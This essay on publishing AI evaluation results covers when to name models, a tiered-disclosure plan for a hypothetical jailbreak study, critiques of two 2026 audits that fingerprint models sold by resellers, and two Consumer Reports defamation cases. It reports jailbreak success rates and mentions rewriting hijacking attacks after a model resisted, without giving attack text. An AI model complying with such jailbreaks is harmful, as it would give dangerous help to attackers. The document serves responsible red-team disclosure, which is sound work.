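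MLCommons listed the judge's error rates as a limitation of version 0.5, calling them "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". For version 1.0, it planned to reduce the error rates and name the models in the results. It did name them, but the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers, up from 29.7%. The two rates were measured on different answers, so the judge may not have become worse. Still, a buyer choosing between two named models may be making the kind of decision for which MLCommons considered the earlier judge too unreliable.

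The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) names models in some comparisons but not in others. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as the closed models with some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. In its Kimi K3 assessment, it left the leading US models unnamed. Readers may guess that one of them is Mythos Preview, because AISI had already published that model's results on the same cyber range, but they cannot be sure enough to ask its developer for a reply.

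Naming a model helps buyers, lets other researchers repeat the test, and gives the developer a chance to contest the result. If an evaluator reports only that "Model C" failed, the developer may not know that the result concerns its product, and so cannot point out that the evaluator used the wrong settings. MLCommons gave the developers of the eight models it evaluated 14 days' notice.

Evaluators have good reasons to replace model names with codes when they need a developer's cooperation. A developer may refuse to provide an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, if every bad result will appear under its name. A code can also protect users while the developer repairs a serious flaw. Neither reason is strong for open-weight models, because evaluators can download them without permission and developers cannot repair copies others already have. People who run such a model can add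 their own filters, but only if they know it is vulnerable.

Replacing model names with codes also casts suspicion on models that did well. If a report says that one of five well-known products is easy to hijack but doesn't name it, customers have some reason to avoid all five. If the evaluator doesn't publish the version either, readers can't check whether the weak model was already obsolete.

Evaluators should name models by default, and use a code only for a stated reason and until a stated date. To make the delay easier to trust, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of a random number and the list that matches codes to names, then release both on the promised date. Readers can then confirm that the evaluator did not swap two models in the meantime.

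### Sorting one report

Suppose an evaluator plans to test three models in November 2026 with 40 published jailbreaks, using requests about cyberattacks and biology. Before the tests, she announces that she will publish all cyber results immediately and all biology results on 1 March 2027. One jailbreak gets Model X to answer 52 of 60 biology requests but does not work on the other two models. Model X's developer expects to need until February to fix the flaw.

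The evaluator gives restricted material to auditors and government institutes that have signed an agreement. Withheld material goes only to Model X's developer and to one government laboratory with secure facilities.

| Material | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names, versions, settings, test dates and active safeguards for all three models | Public | Readers need to know what she tested |
| Cyber success rates and the judge's error rates for each model | Public | They help buyers without revealing a method |
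| One sample request with the dangerous details removed | Public | It shows what kind of help she asked for |
| Biology success rates for all three models | Restricted until 1 March, then public | Delaying all three avoids pointing to Model X |
| Cyber prompts and answers, and the judge's instructions | Restricted | Auditors can score the answers again, and developers cannot train on the test |
| Which jailbreak works on Model X, and how | Withheld until the fix, then restricted | An attacker could use it now, and variations may work later |
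| Model X's answers to the biology requests | Withheld | They remain dangerous after the fix |

In December she publishes this summary:

> In November 2026 we tried 40 jailbreaks on each of 50 cyber requests for each model, through the developers' APIs with default safeguards on. Model X 2.1 gave usable help in 240 of 2,000 attempts (12%), Model Y 4.0 in 90 (4.5%) and Model Z 1.5 in 410 (20.5%). An outside auditor rescored 200 of the answers and disagreed with our judge on nine. We are withholding the prompts and answers to prevent misuse. We will publish the biology results for all three models on 1 March 2027, as we announced before the tests. The SHA-256 hash below covers our complete records, including those results.

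If Model X's developer misses its February target, the evaluator can still publish the biology success rates on 1 March and keep the method secret. The laboratory holds the complete records and can use the fingerprint to confirm that the published rates match the ones the evaluator had in December, before the developer could press for changes.

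## Findings that could read as accusations

An evaluator who reports only a measurement can still seem to accuse a company of dishonesty, especially if the measurement suggests that customers did not get the model they paid for. Two 2026 audits of services that sell access to AI models produced such findings. The researchers tried to avoid accusations, but some of their sentences go further than their data.

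### A fingerprint from one-word answers

Many customers reach a model through a reseller or an aggregator, a company that passes requests on to other companies' servers. They see the model's name and its answers but not the model itself, so a seller could run a cheaper model under the same name. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) developed a check for this that costs a few cents at most.

The check relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. He put ten such requests to 165 models on the aggregator OpenRouter, in four languages, and repeated most of them 30 times. To compare two models' answers to a request, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

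**JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)**, where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the shares of each answer from the two models, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The result is 0 if the models give every answer equally often and 1 if they never give the same answer. If one model always says "heads" and the other says it half the time, the distance is 0.31. Bruckner averaged the distances over all 40 combinations of request and language:

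| What he compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 (median) |
| The same model from two providers | 0.227 (median) |
| Two different models | 0.463 (median) |
| Writer's Palmyra X5 and the open-weight Qwen3-235B | 0.141 |

The last row could easily read as an accusation, because Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own proprietary model. Bruckner calls the two models "distributionally indistinguishable". They are certainly very close, but his baseline of 0.140 compares half-samples, and smaller samples from one source differ more by chance. He does not make clear whether the 0.141 also compares half-samples. If it compares full samples, two copies of one model should have scored below 0.140, and the match is less close than it looks.

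Bruckner says he presents every finding with its innocent explanations, and names updated weights, approved compression and caching. These can explain why two copies of one model differ, but not why two models with different names match. A better explanation to offer for Palmyra X5 would be that its developer may have started from Qwen's open weights. Bruckner's data include such a case, Cogito v2.1, which has a documented DeepSeek base and came closest to DeepSeek's models.

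Bruckner also writes that in 10 of 34 cases where two providers served the same model, the answers differ "more than two distinct models typically do". This is plainly too strong. His cutoff was the 5th percentile of distances between different models, so he showed only that these pairs differ more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. One pair he highlights, GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure, had a distance of 0.392, which is less than the typical distance of 0.463 between different models.

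### False alarms and the right to reply

An auditor has to choose a threshold to turn distances into a verdict. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, 7.3% of genuine models fail the check and 7.3% of wrong ones pass. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests) run the wrong model. The check would catch about nine of them, but it would also flag about seven of the 90 that run the right model. An auditor who called all 16 sellers dishonest would falsely accuse about seven. The number of false accusations could be higher, since the check is less accurate when the reference answers come from a different provider.

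Bruckner did not notify any company before publication. He argues that coordinated disclosure does not apply because his findings enable no attack and leave nothing to patch. That is a good reason not to have an embargo, but advance notice also lets a company correct mistakes. If he had notified companies after collecting his data, the notice could not have changed the data, and Writer might have explained the match in one sentence.

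He did release the raw answers with their times and providers, and he offers to include substantiated replies in later versions. This lets a company contest the finding, though only after readers have seen it. With its main conditions, the finding could read:

> In July 2026 we compared one-word answers from 165 models on OpenRouter. The answers from the endpoint listed as Writer's Palmyra X5 and those from Qwen3-235B were about as similar as two sets of answers from one model usually are. The two may share a base model, or OpenRouter may have sent our requests to the wrong model. We did not ask Writer for an explanation before publication.

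### Resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell them. They searched the code that researchers publish with their papers and found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. They then tested three services, with eight models on each, between September and December 2025.

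To identify the models, they used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds which of 60 known models gives the most similar answers. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest model was not the one advertised. Another three matched the right model unusually poorly. The 11 mismatches fall into quite different groups:

| Nearest known model | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
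| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |
| Another model from the same developer | 3 | DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model |
| A model from a different developer | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B |

Chance cannot explain so many mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the checks on honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the chance of at least one would still be about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴), so any single mismatch needs more evidence. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

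The title's "fake models" suggests that the resellers sold cheap models as expensive ones. That does not fit the first group well, because OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. In two of the other cases in that group, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. When discussing one of these resellers, the paper describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cheaper model, which is true of that reseller's prices but not of Google's.

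The GLM-4-9B result also needs careful wording. LLMmap always returns the closest match among its 60 models, even if the real model is not one of them. The two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, although GLM-4-9B is far smaller. The endpoints may have run another strong model, or GPT-5 with changes that altered its fingerprint. The evidence supports "did not match GPT-5" much better than "was GLM-4-9B", yet the paper lists the case as "deception evidence" and calls it a "cheap-for-premium swap".

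Services with a correct fingerprint did not always perform normally either. All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's score on a medical exam fell from 83.82% to about 37%. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut the model's reasoning to save money. The scores fell by almost the same amount on all three, so another possible cause is a shared supplier or a setting that none of them passed on correctly.

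### Deception and intent

Zhang and colleagues disclaim any finding about intent. They also write that when a seller offers one model and the fingerprint matches another, the evidence "establishes a deceptive model claim". "Deceptive" can describe the effect on a buyer, but most readers will take it to mean that the seller lied. One of the three resellers draws on more than 54 upstream suppliers, so it may not have known what it was selling. "Inaccurate" would fit the evidence better:

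> Between September and December 2025 we tested 24 endpoints from three resellers. On 11 of them, the answers were closest to those of a model other than the one advertised. In four of those cases, the closest model was larger or newer than the advertised one. Our method wrongly flags about 3% of checks on endpoints that serve the advertised model. We do not know which models the resellers ran, or whether they or their suppliers substituted any.

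The researchers chose milder words for the people who had used the services. They are sending the papers' authors "provenance alerts", which they distinguish from allegations of misconduct. Each alert states that the paper's public code appears to call a shadow API and suggests checking the model or repeating the experiments on an official service. "Appears" is the right word because public code does not prove that every published result came from it. The researchers also withhold the titles of the 187 papers, because no rule had required their authors to verify an endpoint and they may not have known of the risk.

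The researchers reported the substitutions to the official developers but did not contact the resellers, who might have changed their services during the study. That was a good reason to wait until the measurements were complete, but the researchers could then have asked each reseller where it got its models. A reply is less necessary because the paper refers to the resellers by letters, but it also prints the first and last letters of their names and parts of their web addresses, so someone who knows the market might recognise them.

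Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing. Zhang and colleagues report this without claiming that their audit was the cause. Using the word "deceptive" does not show the same restraint.

### An inaccurate phrase in a loudspeaker review

Companies sometimes sue over test reports. Two American cases against Consumers Union, the nonprofit publisher of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, were largely about how it had worded its findings.

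In May 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901, an unusual loudspeaker system, and wrote that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued for product disparagement, or harming a company through a false statement about its product. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the trial judge sided with the magazine on most issues but found this sentence false because the sound wandered "along the wall" between the speakers, not about the room.

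Because the judge had classified Bose as a public figure, the company had to prove both that the sentence was false and, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was published with "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It does not require ill will. The reviewer testified that by "about the room" he had meant "along the wall". The judge did not believe him and ruled for Bose, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

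The Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three. It decided that appeals judges must examine for themselves whether the record proves actual malice, and that this record did not prove it. The reviewer's attempt to defend his phrase in court did not show that he knew it was inaccurate when he published it. The Court did not decide that the phrase was accurate, and Consumers Union had to defend it until 1984, 14 years after the review.

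### A changed driving course

In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable". Judge Tashima of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the magazine based the rating on the Samurai's tendency to roll over in accident-avoidance tests. Suzuki sued for $60 million in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

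Suzuki claimed that Consumers Union had rigged the tests. According to *Court Asked to Let Businesses Protect Their Good Name from False Reports* (2000), by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Suzuki in court, the Samurai had completed 37 runs on the standard course at up to 56.6 miles per hour without rolling over. The testers then changed the course, and the Samurai tipped up on the new one. Suzuki also objected to the claim that the tests had shown the vehicle "easily rolls over in turns", a phrase from the company's statement quoted in The Auto Channel's *Court Again Rules Consumer Reports Must Face Trial on Suzuki's Charges* (2003).

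A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals panel revived it in June 2002. The panel held that Suzuki had enough evidence of actual malice for a jury to consider. It did not hold that Consumers Union had rigged the tests or knowingly published a falsehood. Anyone citing the decision should use the amended opinion of May 2003, because the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003) withdrew the 2002 version.

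The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, over the dissent of 11 judges. *Court permits disparagement suit against Consumer Reports* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003) quotes one of them, Alex Kozinski, who thought the magazine had disclosed its methods thoroughly and candidly and warned that a trial would mean "the death of consumer ratings". In November 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court declined review in a single line, without ruling on who was right (*Consumers Union of United States Inc v. Suzuki Motor Corp et al*, 2003).

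The parties settled in 2004, before any trial, so no court decided whether the changed course was fair. Consumers Union (2013) says it paid Suzuki nothing and issued no retraction. But in a joint statement reported by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the parties said Consumers Union "never intended to state or imply" that the Samurai easily rolls over in routine driving. Before the settlement, the Reporters Committee reported that Consumers Union had already spent more than $5 million on its defence.

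Changing a test after a product passes is not improper in itself. CAISI did so when it wrote new hijacking attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it published the success rates of both the old and the new attacks. An evaluator who changes a test should likewise report the earlier results and the reason for the change:

> Model X refused in all 37 attempts with our first method. Real attackers adapt to the model they face, so we rewrote the method for Model X, which then complied in 6 of 20 attempts.

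Full disclosure makes a charge of rigging harder to sustain, though it may not prevent a lawsuit.

### Limits of the two cases

Even in American law, these cases don't settle whether a plaintiff must always prove actual malice in a product-disparagement case. Bose did not dispute on appeal that it had to, and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the general question, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. An evaluator therefore can't assume she will have the same protection.

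The actual-malice rule comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Bruckner works in Prague, and Zhang and colleagues work in Germany. A company that objected to either audit might be able to sue in those countries, under different rules on who has to prove what. An evaluator who publishes internationally needs legal advice covering the places where she works and where the companies she names do business.

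A contract can restrict a report that defamation law would allow. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent, a restriction known as a DeWitt clause. An AI service's terms may restrict testing as well as publication. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying access from unofficial resellers may have broken the developers' terms, although they did it only for the audit.

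Testers who use an aggregator may have to follow the terms of the aggregator, the company running the model and the model's developer. They should read all three before testing and save dated copies, because terms change. If a clause requires consent, they should ask for it in writing.

### Tests for an editorial claim

Before publishing a sentence that names a company, an evaluator can check it for claims about motive, blame or a general property. If it implies a motive, she can ask whether her data would look different if the company had acted in good faith. If it assigns blame, she can ask who else could have caused the result. If it claims a general property, it also covers versions, conditions or products she did not test.

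| Draft sentence | What the data cannot show | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Reseller R lied about selling Model X." | Motive: R may have believed its supplier | "The answers from R's endpoint did not match those of Model X." |
| "Developer D's carelessness caused the leak." | Blame: a customer's settings may have caused it | "The leak occurred with the settings listed below. We did not determine who chose them." |
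| "The Samurai easily rolls over in turns." | General property: the vehicle tipped up on a changed course | "The Samurai tipped up on our changed course but did not roll over in 37 runs on the standard one." |

A sentence that fails one of these tests may still be true, and an evaluator can keep it if she has further evidence. For example, emails in which a reseller discusses swapping models could support a claim about motive, which a fingerprint cannot do. Without such evidence, adding "in our opinion" to "Reseller R lied" does not help much, because readers will assume the evaluator knows something she has not told them.

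Advice and ratings also go beyond the measurement, but readers can judge them if the evaluator gives her reasons and keeps them separate from the results. After an audit like that of Zhang and colleagues, she could write:

> We advise researchers to use official services where they can. On 11 of the 24 unofficial endpoints we tested, the answers did not match the advertised model.
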